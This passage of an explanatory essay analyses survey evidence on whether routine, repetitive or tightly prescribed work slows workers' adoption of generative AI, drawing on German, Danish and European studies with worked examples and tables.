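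The researchers call the evidence illustrative rather than definitive. The scoring method has some odd results, such as low scores for managers' tasks because the task descriptions are vague. The researchers also accept that accounting jobs may instead have fallen because clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

Their data stop in 2018, but the theory implies that earlier automation would leave generative AI plenty to do in some jobs and very little in others. An accounting clerk whose software reconciles the accounts now spends more time finding out why two figures don't match and explaining the answer to a colleague. A chatbot could help with much of that. But an inventory clerk whose software tracks the stock spends more time moving and counting it, which a chatbot cannot do.

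Office jobs seem to have changed in the way accounting clerks' jobs did more often than in the way inventory clerks' jobs did. Between 1980 and 2018, the expertise score rose nearly four times as fast in clerical and administrative jobs as in the workforce as a whole. Jobs varied around that average, but it is evidence against the idea that automation generally left office workers with only the simplest tasks.

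Earlier automation also makes "routine job" an ambiguous label. In *How Important are Within-Occupation Task Changes for Wage Growth?*, Bachmann, Demir and colleagues (2026) used 25 years of administrative records to follow workers in initially routine occupations. Occupations that stayed routine had substantial wage penalties, while those that became less routine had stable or even rising wages. If accounting clerks now use generative AI a lot, a researcher with an old routineness score will record fast adoption in a routine job, while one who asks the clerks about their present tasks may record fast adoption in a job that is no longer very routine.

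### A clerk who handles only the exceptions

In the earlier example, AI saved the shop clerk a minute on each of 100 messages a day, so it took 24 working days to save the 40 hours spent setting it up. If automatic templates already answered 80 of those messages, AI would still save a minute on each of the other 20, but it would take 120 working days to save 40 hours.

But the templates didn't work for the remaining messages, so these probably take longer than average to answer, and AI might save more than a minute on each. The table shows results for different savings per message.

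| Minutes saved per exception | Minutes saved per day | Working days to repay 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 24 |
| 10 | 200 | 12 |

If AI saves five minutes per exception, the templates don't change how long it takes to repay its cost. If it saves more than that, it repays its cost faster in the shop with templates than in the original example. If older software handles a share *a* of the messages, AI has to save 1/(1 − *a*) times as much time on each remaining message to repay its set-up cost as quickly. With 90% of messages automated, it would have to save ten minutes on each exception, and with 95%, twenty minutes.

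Savings that large may be uncommon. In the American customer-support study, AI saved only slightly more time on moderately rare problems than on the most common ones, and no more on the rarest, so rarity alone multiplied the saving by far less than five. Rare topics are not quite the same as messages a template can't handle, since a common question can be badly worded, but the comparison suggests that the time saved on exceptions often won't make up for the lost volume. Exceptions also take longer to check. If the clerk needs two minutes to check each draft, AI has to save seven minutes on the drafting to save five overall.

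AI would be more worthwhile in this example if it took less time to set up. If the shop's existing system already connects to its order records, adding a language model might take 8 hours instead of 40. Saving one minute on each of 20 exceptions a day would recover those 8 hours in 24 working days.

The other is a change in the number of clerks. Suppose the shop originally had five clerks who together answered 500 messages a day. Once templates answer 400, one clerk can handle the remaining 100, provided that each message takes no longer than before. The employer's total saving from AI falls from 500 minutes a day to 100, so it takes 24 days instead of about five to save the 40 hours spent on a shared set-up. Earlier automation has made AI less worthwhile for the employer to adopt, but the remaining clerk still answers 100 messages a day and would still save 100 minutes by using a chatbot.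 A survey of workers would include only the clerk who stayed, so it might show no sign that earlier automation had slowed adoption.

### Skill with the old tool

Even if AI would work better than existing software, people who are good at using that software may not want to switch. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) modeled this problem mathematically in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*. In their model, a worker becomes more productive by learning through use how best to operate a technology, but each technology limits how productive the worker can become. To keep improving, the worker must eventually switch to a better technology and lose some of the skill acquired with the old one, with larger technological leaps causing greater losses.

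Suppose a clerk can answer at most 100 messages a day with the old system and 130 with a new one. An experienced clerk already answers 95, while a recruit answers 60. Both would answer 78 in their first weeks with the new system, so switching immediately gains the recruit 18 messages a day but loses the experienced clerk 17. If the experienced clerk has a daily target of 90, switching may look like a bad idea even though they would eventually answer more messages with the new system. If they keep the old system, the recruit can overtake them, as also happens in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model.

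The theory could also apply to employers. A firm that has spent years refining its templates and training staff to use them has more to lose from a new system than a firm that answers everything by hand.

It is less clear that the theory predicts slow adoption in routine jobs in particular. An analyst who has used the same statistics program for ten years may have as much skill to lose as a payroll clerk. Repetition may help the clerk master the old tool sooner, but that reflects experience, not how codifiable the work is. Henseke also finds that exposure leads to use more readily in countries where more workers regularly use computers, which suggests that skill with computers may carry over to AI.

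How much workers have to change to use generative AI depends on how it is introduced. If an employer replaces the whole customer-service system, even an expert has to learn where everything is. A worker who opens a chatbot in another window keeps the old system and the skill that goes with it, and can return to the old method after one bad answer. Trying the chatbot then takes a few minutes, if the employer allows it.

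## Do fixed procedures keep workers from trying generative AI?

Opening a chatbot takes a few seconds, but putting one to use at work takes several steps. Suppose the clerk at the online shop wonders whether a chatbot could help her answer complaints about damaged parcels. She has to:

- find a use, by noticing that a chatbot might do part of the task well
- test it on real complaints and compare its drafts with her own replies
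- change the way she does the task, perhaps by getting a draft before she looks up the order
- answer for any errors, such as the promise of a refund that the shop never gives

A fixed procedure can block every step of trying generative AI for a worker who answers a shop's customer messages. If the shop allows four minutes per message, she has little time to look for uses or test them. If she must pick from approved wordings, she can't use a chatbot's draft, however well written. If the software makes her look up the order before it opens the reply box, she can't change the sequence. And if she promises a wrong refund, the shop may blame the procedure if she followed it, but will blame her if she used an unapproved chatbot.

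She also takes the risk while the shop gets most of the benefit, because it can send her another message whenever she saves a minute. An analyst who finishes a report early can more easily keep some of the time saved, and probably had more say in how to write it.

This argument applies to prescribed work, whether or not the work is repetitive. It applies to some highly skilled jobs, such as a pharmacist's, but not to a freelancer who translates product labels all day with whatever software she likes. The clerk lacks task discretion, or control over how she does her own work. She might still get the procedure changed if she had organisational influence, a say in decisions beyond her own tasks. Henseke finds that adoption rises more steeply with exposure to generative AI when workers have more of this influence.

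### A ceiling on use

A simple model of the worker's choice comes from Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*. A worker uses AI for a share *a* of her tasks, and her net gain is

a × B − c(a)

Here B is what she would gain by using AI for all her tasks. B is larger if her employer has built AI into the workflow, and can be larger still if the employer has also explained clearly how to use it. The cost c(a) covers the effort of experimenting and the risk that early mistakes will harm her career. It rises faster the more she uses AI, and it is lower where workers trust their managers. She increases her use until the cost of a little more equals the gain from it.

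Suppose a worker would gain B = 6 hours a week by using AI for all her tasks, and using it for a share a of them takes 10a² hours. She does best by using AI for 30% of her tasks, which gains her 1.8 hours and takes 0.9. If AI improves and B doubles to 12 hours, she does best by using it for 60%.

Makridis doesn't include fixed procedures in the model, but they would set an upper limit on *a*. The table compares this worker with one who is allowed to choose her own method for only 10% of her tasks.

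| Share of tasks done with AI | B = 6 hours | B = 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose her methods | 30% | 60% |
| Free to choose for 10% of tasks | 10% | 10% |

Doubling what AI could do doubles the free worker's use of it but doesn't change use by the worker bound by fixed procedures. Adoption should therefore rise less with exposure where procedures are fixed, and the gap between the two kinds of worker should be largest in the most exposed jobs. A survey that asks only whether people ever use AI could miss this, because both workers would say yes. But the ceiling might also stop some people from starting. When B is 6 hours, the ceiling cuts the net gain from 0.9 hours a week to 0.5, which may be too little to justify learning a new tool.

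Not every rule is an obstacle, though. Makridis used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees, surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar employees to use AI several times a week. The strategy didn't necessarily cause the use, since frequent users may pay more attention to their employer's plans. Still, employees have less to fear from using a chatbot if they know exactly when it's allowed.

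Makridis also found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently in early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees who didn't manage anyone. That fits the argument, since leaders have more freedom in how they work, but they probably also spend more of the day reading and writing.

### Computers came through the employer

Economists linked technology to workers' discretion long before ChatGPT. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on American firms to show that computers, the reorganisation of work and new products were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that also had the others. In the working-paper version, Bresnahan and colleagues (1999) describe the reorganisation as broader responsibilities for ordinary workers, more decentralised decisions and more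 self-managing teams.

The explanation was that computers gave managers more data than they could handle, so firms that wanted to benefit had to pass some of the analysis and decisions down to other staff. According to Green's summary of the results in *Employee Involvement, Technology and Job Tasks*, decentralised workplaces used more computer capital and got more productivity from it.

Green's research suggests that how closely work is prescribed depends partly on managers' choices, not only on the task. *Employee Involvement, Technology and Evolution in Job Skills* (Green, 2012) used British surveys of workers from 1992 to 2006 and found that planning one's own work, reading and writing, and other communication tasks had grown especially fast. The working paper version reports that employee involvement, which includes consultation, teamwork and more autonomy, increased the use of these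 skills independently of computers. Green argues that management ideas spread unevenly and independently of technology, so two firms with the same software may give their staff very different amounts of freedom.

Bresnahan and colleagues studied what firms invested in, and Green studied which skills workers used, so neither line of research shows that discretion makes workers try new tools. A clerk in 1995 could not have installed her own order system, however much discretion she had.

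According to *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), chatbots and many other AI tools can spread from the bottom up because workers can open them in a web browser for little or no money. Earlier technologies usually spread from the top down because firms had to invest in equipment and training. Fixed procedures did little to stop a technology that only the employer could buy, since the employer also wrote the procedures. Procedures matter much more when adoption depends on workers trying the tools themselves.

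### Who brought AI into German workplaces?

Arntz and colleagues surveyed German employees between July and December 2024 to find out how much AI use had started with workers. They drew a sample of 98,049 people and completed 9,835 interviews, of which they could use 9,410. Because about one in ten took part, they weighted the answers to match the workforce by skill, age and size of firm.

The results showed that about 64% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about 20% used it often or always. Around a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main AI tool, so roughly 43% of all employees relied mainly on a tool they had taken up themselves, and about 21% on one from their employer. If fixed procedures do stop workers from taking up AI tools themselves, they block the more common route to adoption.

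| How often AI users used it | Employer introduced the main tool | Employer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 23% | 41% |
| Sometimes | 32% | 35% |
| Often or always | 45% | 23% |

These figures cover more than generative AI. The definition included any program or machine that independently does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as voice assistants, diagnostic software and robots that work alongside people. Text tools such as ChatGPT and the translation program DeepL were the most common, and more than 80% of AI users used them.

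After accounting for differences in age, job, workplace and region, employees with a degree were about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with no vocational or university qualification, and master craftspeople and technicians were about 35 points more likely. Users also tended to have more complex jobs. Among people who had taken up their main tool themselves, 60% had a job classed as complex, compared with 57% of those whose employer had introduced it and 41% of non-users.

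This doesn't prove that routine work holds people back, because job complexity is not the opposite of routine. Arntz and colleagues measured complexity using a digit in the German occupational code that grades jobs by the skill they require. A courier's job may need little training and still leave the courier free to plan the route. A laboratory technician's job needs much more training but may involve following a written protocol for every sample. People in complex jobs may also use AI more because they have more tasks it can help with.

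Employees with more education and more complex jobs were more likely to have increased their use of AI since 2019, whether or not their employer had introduced it. Employers can rewrite procedures, so if fixed procedures were the main obstacle in simpler jobs, we might expect AI introduced by employers to have reached those jobs more often than AI that workers tried on their own. The survey shows little sign of that. But a job's complexity is a poor measure of how closely fixed procedures govern it, and employers may have started with the staff who were keenest on AI.

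Rules can also hold back employers. Public-sector employees were significantly less likely to have increased their use of AI through an employer-provided tool. Arntz and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that regulation and limited readiness slow employer-led adoption there.

### What changes when the employer encourages it?

Surveys from Denmark provide better evidence on permission. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each time, they invited 115,000 workers and received about 25,000 complete responses. They chose occupations with high exposure to chatbots, including office clerks, customer-support staff, accountants, software developers and teachers, so differences between them are less likely to reflect whether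 chatbots can help at all.

By late 2024, about 43% of these workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots for work, another 21% had permission, and 6% were banned from using them. Among workers without encouragement, 47% had used a chatbot for work and 8% did so daily. With encouragement, the figures were 83% and 21%. Among workers under a ban, the share who had used a chatbot was about a third of the usual level.

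Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, use the same survey to separate encouragement from other kinds of support.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of these | 41% |
| Provided a chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Employers' encouragement is associated with a much larger difference in chatbot use than their buying a chatbot is, though encouragement costs them almost nothing. We would expect this if workers mainly lacked permission, since they could already use ChatGPT for free. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupation, and the results held when they controlled for each worker's mix of tasks and when they measured encouragement by colleagues' reports. But encouragement was not randomly assigned, and employers may encourage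 chatbot use where they expect it to be most useful.

The 2025 paper also gives results by occupation. The table shows how often people who had ever used a chatbot were using it.

| Occupation | Workdays with AI, not encouraged | Workdays with AI, encouraged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | 17% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Accountants | 14% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Customer support | 24% | 44% | 1.8 |
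| Office clerks | 18% | 31% | 1.7 |
| HR professionals | 24% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Journalists | 22% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Financial advisers | 18% | 29% | 1.6 |
| Teachers | 9% | 14% | 1.6 |
| Software developers | 38% | 57% | 1.5 |
| IT support | 28% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Marketing professionals | 39% | 52% | 1.3 |
| All 11 occupations | 23% | 37% | 1.6 |

The ratios are in roughly the order the argument from fixed procedures implies. Encouragement is associated with twice as much use in law and accounting, where rules are strict, and with a much smaller relative increase in marketing. The ratios for customer support and clerical work are above average.

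However, a ratio can be large just because the starting figure is small. In percentage points, customer support still has the largest gap, at 20, but software developers are next at 19, and office clerks are slightly below average at 13. The table also leaves out everyone who has never used a chatbot, including any workers whom a fixed procedure kept from trying one.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that office clerks probably have more freedom to choose their tools than customer-support staff and financial advisers, who often have to work within established IT systems. They offer this to explain why chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved recently into IT support and, to some extent, clerical jobs. In a randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot that they cite, workers mainly adopted the tool for tasks that didn't require coordinating with other people. Clerks and customer-support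 staff might get the same routineness score even though clerks can try a chatbot much more easily.

### Would employer-led adoption avoid the problem?

An employer that introduces AI can find the use, run the tests and rewrite the procedure, and it takes on at least some of the responsibility for errors. Among jobs equally exposed to AI, routine work that follows fixed procedures should therefore hold back worker-led adoption but not employer-led adoption. A fixed procedure might help the employer, because one change to it reaches everyone who must follow it.

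The arguments from repetition and earlier automation imply different patterns, so the question of who introduced the tool could help to tell them apart.

| Argument | Worker-led adoption in routine jobs | Employer-led adoption in routine jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition makes AI worthwhile | Slightly faster | Faster |
| Earlier software already does the work | Slower or unchanged | Slower |
| Fixed procedures prevent experiments | Slower | No slower |

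A survey that doesn't record who introduced the tool combines adoption by employers with adoption by workers themselves. Suppose 20% of workers in both flexible and prescribed jobs use AI because their employer introduced it. Of the rest, half in flexible jobs and a quarter in prescribed jobs start using it on their own. Total use is then 60% in flexible jobs and 40% in prescribed ones. If employer-led adoption rises to 50% in both and the same fractions of the rest start on their own, total use becomes 75% and 62.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.5 without any change in workers' discretion. If fixed procedures are the main obstacle, we would expect routine jobs to be catching up as more employers introduce AI.

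The prediction is less certain when the employer supplies a tool but lets workers decide whether to use it. Taobao's customer-service agents, for example, handled most chats without their AI assistant. Agents don't have that choice when a system sorts messages before they see them.

Neither the German nor the Danish research tests the prediction. Humlum and Vestergaard recorded what employers did but not how routine or prescribed each worker's job was. Arntz and colleagues separated employer-led from worker-led use but did not include routineness in their estimates. A test would need to compare workers who are equally exposed to AI by how prescribed their work is and by who introduced their AI tool. The German survey may already contain most of the data needed, because it also asked employees how much autonomy they had.

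## What did the direct test in 35 European countries find?

Henseke's European study comes closest to the test missing from the German and Danish research. He compared employees in the same occupation who differed in how repetitive their work was, how much control they had over it and how much say they had in wider decisions. He didn't know who had introduced each employee's AI tool, but he could check whether exposure was less likely to lead to AI use when the work was repetitive.

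Repetitive work made adoption rise very slightly less steeply with exposure, by an amount small enough to be chance. Abstract work and organisational influence both made adoption rise clearly more steeply.

### What counted as using AI

The data come from Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025), for which interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 workers aged 16 to 74 between February and November 2024. The target was about 1,000 interviews in most countries. The samples were random, so they include cleaners and machine operators as well as office workers. The interviews took place at home or somewhere neutral, never at work, so people had less reason to hide that they were using a chatbot without permission.

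Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT, Midjourney and three other tools as examples. About 12% said yes. Other surveys found higher figures. The European Commission (2025) reported that 30% of EU workers used AI tools, based on more than 70,000 responses, but Henseke points out that this survey counted anyone who had used an "AI-powered" tool even once in the past year. *AI use at work in Europe* (Yanatma, 2026) reports 15% for 2025, but as a share of all people in the EU, not just workers.

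The wording of Eurofound's question could cause the survey to undercount AI users in repetitive jobs. A clerk who uses a chatbot to draft the same apology fifty times a day might not think of it as simplifying a complex mental task, and so might answer no. An analyst who uses it once a month to plan a report would probably answer yes. The answers also don't show how often people use AI, so if both said yes, the clerk and the analyst would each count as one user.

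Henseke checked the workers' answers against what firms had told Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, the share of workers who used AI and the share of firms that used it had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the question identifies the industries where AI is common, but weaker evidence that clerks and analysts in the same industry understood the question in the same way.

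### One exposure score for each occupation

Henseke measured exposure with an index that he and five colleagues had built. They had language models apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to the tasks in an international survey of adults' skills, and weighted each task by how often workers did it. They labelled the most exposed fifth of jobs as highly exposed. An occupation's score is the share of its workers in highly exposed jobs. Computing professionals and technicians scored highest, while refuse workers and food preparation assistants scored lowest.

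Exposure strongly predicted use. In the least exposed fifth of workers, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers of similar age and sex in the same country, those with exposure one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference fell to 4.9 points when Henseke also accounted for education, computer use, industry and workplace size. Replacing the index with the original human ratings gave similar results.

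The index has only one score for each of about 40 broad occupational groups, some of which combine very different jobs. For example, the international classification puts payroll clerks and stock clerks in the same group, so both get the same exposure score, although a chatbot can probably help payroll clerks with much more of their work than stock clerks.

The score is also the same in every country, although office clerks' work differs between countries. Eurofound (2025) found that 94% of office clerks in Sweden used digital devices at least half of the time, compared with 61% in Greece, and that 55% in Sweden had high autonomy in the order of their tasks, compared with 4.2% in Greece. A Greek clerk who works largely on paper has less use for a chatbot than the score implies.

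### Repetition, discretion and influence

Henseke measured how routine a job is using three yes-or-no questions about whether it involves monotonous tasks, repetitive tasks of less than a minute, and repetitive tasks of less than ten minutes. He combined the answers by factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to go together. The resulting score mainly measures short, repetitive work, because it accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in answers to each question about short tasks but only about a third for the question about monotony.

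That suits a test of the argument that routine work speeds up adoption, but the score doesn't directly measure whether earlier software has already taken over the codifiable work.

Five other questions from the same analysis formed a separate score for abstract tasks, covering unforeseen problems, complex tasks, learning new things, difficult decisions and using foreign languages. The answers were almost unrelated to the routineness score. A claims handler who solves a new problem every eight minutes can therefore score high on both, whereas the routine task intensity index would subtract the abstract work from the routine work.

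Henseke measured prescribed work separately, with an index of task discretion. His index of organisational influence covers four things:

- whether managers consult the employee before setting objectives
- whether the employee helps to improve work processes
- whether the employee can influence important decisions about the work
- whether the employee can apply their own ideas

Bisello (2017) describes a European framework that distinguishes what people do at work from how they do it, and treats routine as part of how they do it. On that view, repetition and prescription both concern how work is organised. They still need separate measures, because an employer could give two clerks the same messages to answer but let only one choose the order and wording.

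### How the comparison works

Henseke wanted to know whether a characteristic such as routineness changes the effect of exposure. His equation, slightly simplified, is

chance of using AI = b₁E + b₂M + b₃(E × M) + controls

Here E is the exposure of the worker's occupation and M is the characteristic. Henseke measured exposure and the four job scores in standard deviations from their averages. The exposure–adoption slope for a worker is b₁ + b₃M. When M is routineness, a positive b₃ means that adoption rises more steeply with exposure in more repetitive jobs, and a negative b₃ means that it rises less steeply.

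The controls include a separate starting level for every occupation, which accounts for all differences in average AI use between occupations, such as programmers and refuse workers, whatever their cause. Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so b₁ can't be estimated separately from these starting levels. The estimate of b₃ then depends on whether differences between workers in the same occupation are larger or smaller in more exposed occupations.

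For example, in a hypothetical occupation with average exposure, 12% of typical workers use AI, compared with 11.5% of those whose work is one standard deviation more repetitive. In another occupation, with exposure one standard deviation higher, the figures are 20% and 19%. The gap widens from half a percentage point to a full point, so b₃ is −0.5 points. It would still be −0.5 if the second pair of figures were 30% and 29%.

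Henseke compared refuse workers with other refuse workers, and programmers with other programmers, so he was less likely to mistake the effect of physical work for an effect of repetition. He also controlled for country, age, sex, education, seniority, part-time work, industry, workplace size, whether workers were born abroad and whether they used a computer almost all the time.

### What he found among 28,007 employees

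For this part of the study, Henseke left out the self-employed, because organisational influence means little to someone who works alone. That left 28,007 employees with complete answers. He tested each characteristic separately, then all together in one model with sex, education, training and workplace size. The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic added to the slope. Standard errors, which measure an estimate's uncertainty, are in brackets, and the last column gives 95% intervals calculated from them.

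| One standard deviation more of... | Tested separately | Tested together | 95% interval, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routineness | −0.7 (0.4) | −0.5 (0.4) | −1.3 to +0.3 |
| Abstract tasks | +3.1 (0.4) | +1.9 (0.5) | +0.9 to +2.9 |
| Task discretion | +1.7 (0.4) | +0.4 (0.4) | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Organisational influence | +2.5 (0.4) | +1.6 (0.5) | +0.6 to +2.6 |

For an employee who is one standard deviation above average on both exposure and routineness, the combination of the two lowers the chance of using AI by half a percentage point in the joint model. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 1.3 points to an increase of 0.3. If the employee scores equally high on abstract tasks instead of routineness, the combination with exposure raises the chance by 1.9 points.

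One standard deviation more repetition would reduce the average slope from 4.9 points to roughly 4.4. At the ends of the interval, the slope would be 3.6 or 5.2. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because the 4.9 comes from a model that included the self-employed and had no separate starting level for each occupation.

If repetition speeds up the conversion of exposure into use, it does so only weakly. The survey was large enough to detect a strong effect, since the estimates for abstract tasks and organisational influence had similar standard errors and were clearly different from zero. It is still quite possible that repetition slows the conversion slightly, because the estimate for routineness, when tested separately, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

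One standard deviation is also a modest difference for a score built from three yes-or-no questions. Henseke's analysis implies weights that put someone who answered yes to all three at least 2.6 standard deviations above someone who answered no to all three. Across a gap of 2.6, the joint estimate is a 1.3-point reduction in the slope, with an interval from −3.4 to +0.7. The lower end would remove about two-thirds of the average slope, so routine work could hold back adoption considerably in the most repetitive jobs. The upper end would slightly increase the slope.

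The estimate for abstract tasks suggests that generative AI spreads most readily among workers whose jobs involve solving problems and learning, even within the same occupation. Translation may explain part of the effect, because the abstract score includes the use of foreign languages and chatbots are an obvious tool for translating. Repetition doesn't seem to cancel the advantage, since a worker one standard deviation above average on both abstract tasks and repetition would still have a slope about 1.4 points steeper than a worker with average scores.

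### Does discretion matter if influence matters more?

If fixed procedures stop workers from trying AI, workers with more task discretion should have a steeper slope. When Henseke tests discretion separately, their slope is 1.7 points steeper. In the joint model, the difference falls to 0.4 points and could easily be zero. Henseke concludes that influence over how work is organised matters, rather than control over one's own tasks.

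That conclusion may be too firm. Employees with a say in how their workplace runs usually also have more freedom in their own work, so the two effects are hard to separate. The joint model estimates what discretion adds among people with the same influence. But influence may work partly by increasing discretion, as when a clerk gets a rigid procedure relaxed and is then free to try a chatbot. The intervals for the two effects also overlap a good deal, so the survey does not establish that one matters more than the other.

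Organisational influence could help employees adopt AI. Those whom managers consult about a new system may learn about it sooner and trust it more, and they can object to procedures that would prevent its use. Alternatively, employers may consult people who already take an interest in new tools. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* reports that workers have become less able to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas. If influence helps people take up AI, that trend will tend to slow adoption.

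The study therefore gives some support to the idea that fixed procedures slow adoption, but its estimate for routineness does not. Even when Henseke tested routineness without holding discretion or influence constant, the slope fell by only 0.7 points. That figure should include any effect that repetitive work has by leaving people less freedom.

### The missing direct effect

Henseke reports how routineness changes the slope (b₃), but not its direct effect on AI use at average exposure (b₂). He also controlled for routineness when he studied the gap between men and women, but did not publish its coefficient there either. Without b₂, we can't tell whether people in repetitive jobs use AI more or less than others in the same occupation.

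The table shows how much AI use differs between a worker with a repetitive job and an average worker in the same occupation, for three invented direct effects. The slope falls by 0.5 points in every row.

| Direct effect of routineness | Exposure one standard deviation below average | Average exposure | Exposure one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
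| −0.5 points | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| +2 points | +2.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

Repetitive work slows adoption at every level of exposure shown in the top row and speeds it at every level in the bottom row, even though it slightly flattens the slope there. The published estimates fit all three rows equally well.

Other results in the study make the middle row more likely. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, only 1.5% of workers used AI, so the top row would be right only if almost nobody with repetitive work in those jobs used it. The bottom row would be right only if they used it at more than twice the average rate, in jobs where a chatbot is of little use. As expected, the gap in use between men and women was larger where AI use was much more common. It was about zero in the least exposed occupations and 7.5 percentage points in the most exposed.

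If repetitive work makes no difference to AI use in jobs one standard deviation below average exposure, the joint estimate implies that it lowers use by half a point at average exposure and by one point at one standard deviation above it. The interval for the second figure runs from −2.6 to +0.6. This calculation depends on that starting assumption and a straight-line model, so it can't replace the missing coefficient, but it suggests that a large direct effect in either direction is unlikely.

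### What the controls remove

Comparing people in the same occupation solves one problem but removes some of the evidence. If firms hand data entry to AI quickly because nearly everyone who does it repeats the same short task, every data-entry worker would have a high chance of using AI. The whole effect would then be included in the occupation's starting level. That would leave only differences between more and less repetitive data-entry jobs to compare, which may be few.

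If older software reached some occupations long ago and left little for generative AI to do, the starting levels would also remove that effect. Henseke's result is therefore about repetitive and varied jobs within occupations, and doesn't settle whether routine occupations as a whole adopt AI quickly or slowly.

The differences that remain may partly reflect how people describe their work. CEC European Managers, which represents managers' associations, notes that nearly half of the workers in the survey reported monotonous tasks. Two people with identical jobs could give different answers, especially if one is bored. Random differences in reporting push an estimate towards zero. If they made up half of the variation in routineness within occupations, the true change in the slope would be about twice the estimate, at −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.6. Any speeding up of adoption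 by routine work would still be small, but routine work could hold adoption back twice as much as the uncorrected interval suggests.

Controlling for computer use raises a similar problem. A worker who repeats a task all day at a packing table has little chance to open a chatbot. If this worker has no computer because the work is repetitive, the lack of a computer is part of the effect of routine work, and the control removes it from the comparison of AI use rates. In offices, earlier automation may have had the opposite effect by putting clerks in front of a screen all day, where a chatbot is easy to reach, and the control removes that advantage as well.

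However, Henseke let computer use change only the level of AI use, not the slope. If people with repetitive work in exposed occupations use computers less often, that could still flatten the slope somewhat. The small negative effect of repetitive work in his results may therefore partly reflect lower computer use.

Differences between countries could have the same effect. The model for routineness gives each country its own starting level but not its own slope, which Henseke found was far steeper in some countries than in others. If repetitive work is more common where the slope is flat, it will appear to hold back adoption even if it makes no difference within any country.

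### Clerks and packers in one score

The survey questions don't distinguish repetitive computer work from repetitive manual work. A clerk who approves a refund every three minutes and a packer who fills a box every three minutes would both answer yes to the question about tasks under ten minutes, even though generative AI could do a lot of the clerk's work and almost none of the packer's.

Comparing workers in the same occupation deals with much of this, since clerks and packers belong to different occupations, but it doesn't help when one broad group contains both kinds of work. Among payroll and stock clerks, someone with a high routineness score might process similar payslips all day or scan similar boxes. Henseke's model gives both workers the same exposure score and treats their repetition as the same.

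An average could then hide two large effects. If repetition on a screen steepened the slope by 2 points, repetition with the hands flattened it by 3 points, and each accounted for half of the variation, the combined estimate would be

(2 − 3) ÷ 2 = −0.5 points

That is Henseke's joint estimate, even though repetition in this example considerably speeds adoption for everyone whose work a chatbot could do. The numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that the real effects are this large, but only separate estimates for the two kinds of work could rule out such effects. The survey recorded how often people use a computer, so a researcher could start by repeating the analysis among those who use one nearly all day.

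### Could the forces cancel out?

Even among office workers, a small estimate might mean that repetition has little effect, or that it has two strong effects in opposite directions. A repetitive job might be easy for an employer to automate, which would raise AI use, but the person who does it might have no freedom to experiment, which would lower it.

If a lack of discretion were hiding a strong accelerating effect of repetition, Henseke's estimate for routineness should rise a lot once the model holds discretion and influence constant. It rises from −0.7 to −0.5 points, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. This is only a partial check, because other characteristics entered the model at the same time, but it shows no sign of a large hidden acceleration.

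Henseke's check did not include a measure of how much of each job older software already did, so earlier automation could still be offsetting the benefits of repetition. He also could not separate tools that workers found themselves from tools that employers introduced. If repetition encourages employers to introduce AI but discourages workers from trying it, the overall effect will depend on which route is more common. In Germany, worker-led use was about twice as common as employer-led use in 2024. If employers have since introduced more of the tools, the same survey might now give a different estimate. Henseke expects the number of users to have changed a lot since 2024, but thinks the conditions under which exposure leads to use are more durable.

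### Does AI make work less monotonous?

Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* reports that people who use generative AI tend to have fewer monotonous tasks, particularly if they are professionals or managers. People with varied work may be more likely to take up AI, or AI may take over some of its users' monotonous tasks. The survey interviewed each worker only once, so it can't show whether a job was repetitive before the worker started using AI.

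The second possibility could make repetitive work appear to hold back AI adoption when it doesn't. Suppose an exposed occupation has 100 workers with repetitive jobs and 100 with varied jobs, and 20 in each group start using AI. AI then takes over enough of the dull work that five of the users with repetitive jobs now describe their jobs as varied. An interviewer would now find 15 users among 95 people with repetitive jobs (16%) and 25 among 105 with varied jobs (24%). Repetition would appear to reduce AI use by eight percentage points, although both groups adopted it at the same rate. Exposed occupations have more users, so the false gap would be larger there and would flatten the slope.

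Henseke's figures suggest this was not happening on a large scale in 2024. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI. To reduce this problem, Henseke grouped computer users into 344 combinations of country and broad occupation. He predicted each group's AI use from its occupation's exposure and the country's average AI use, excluding the group itself.

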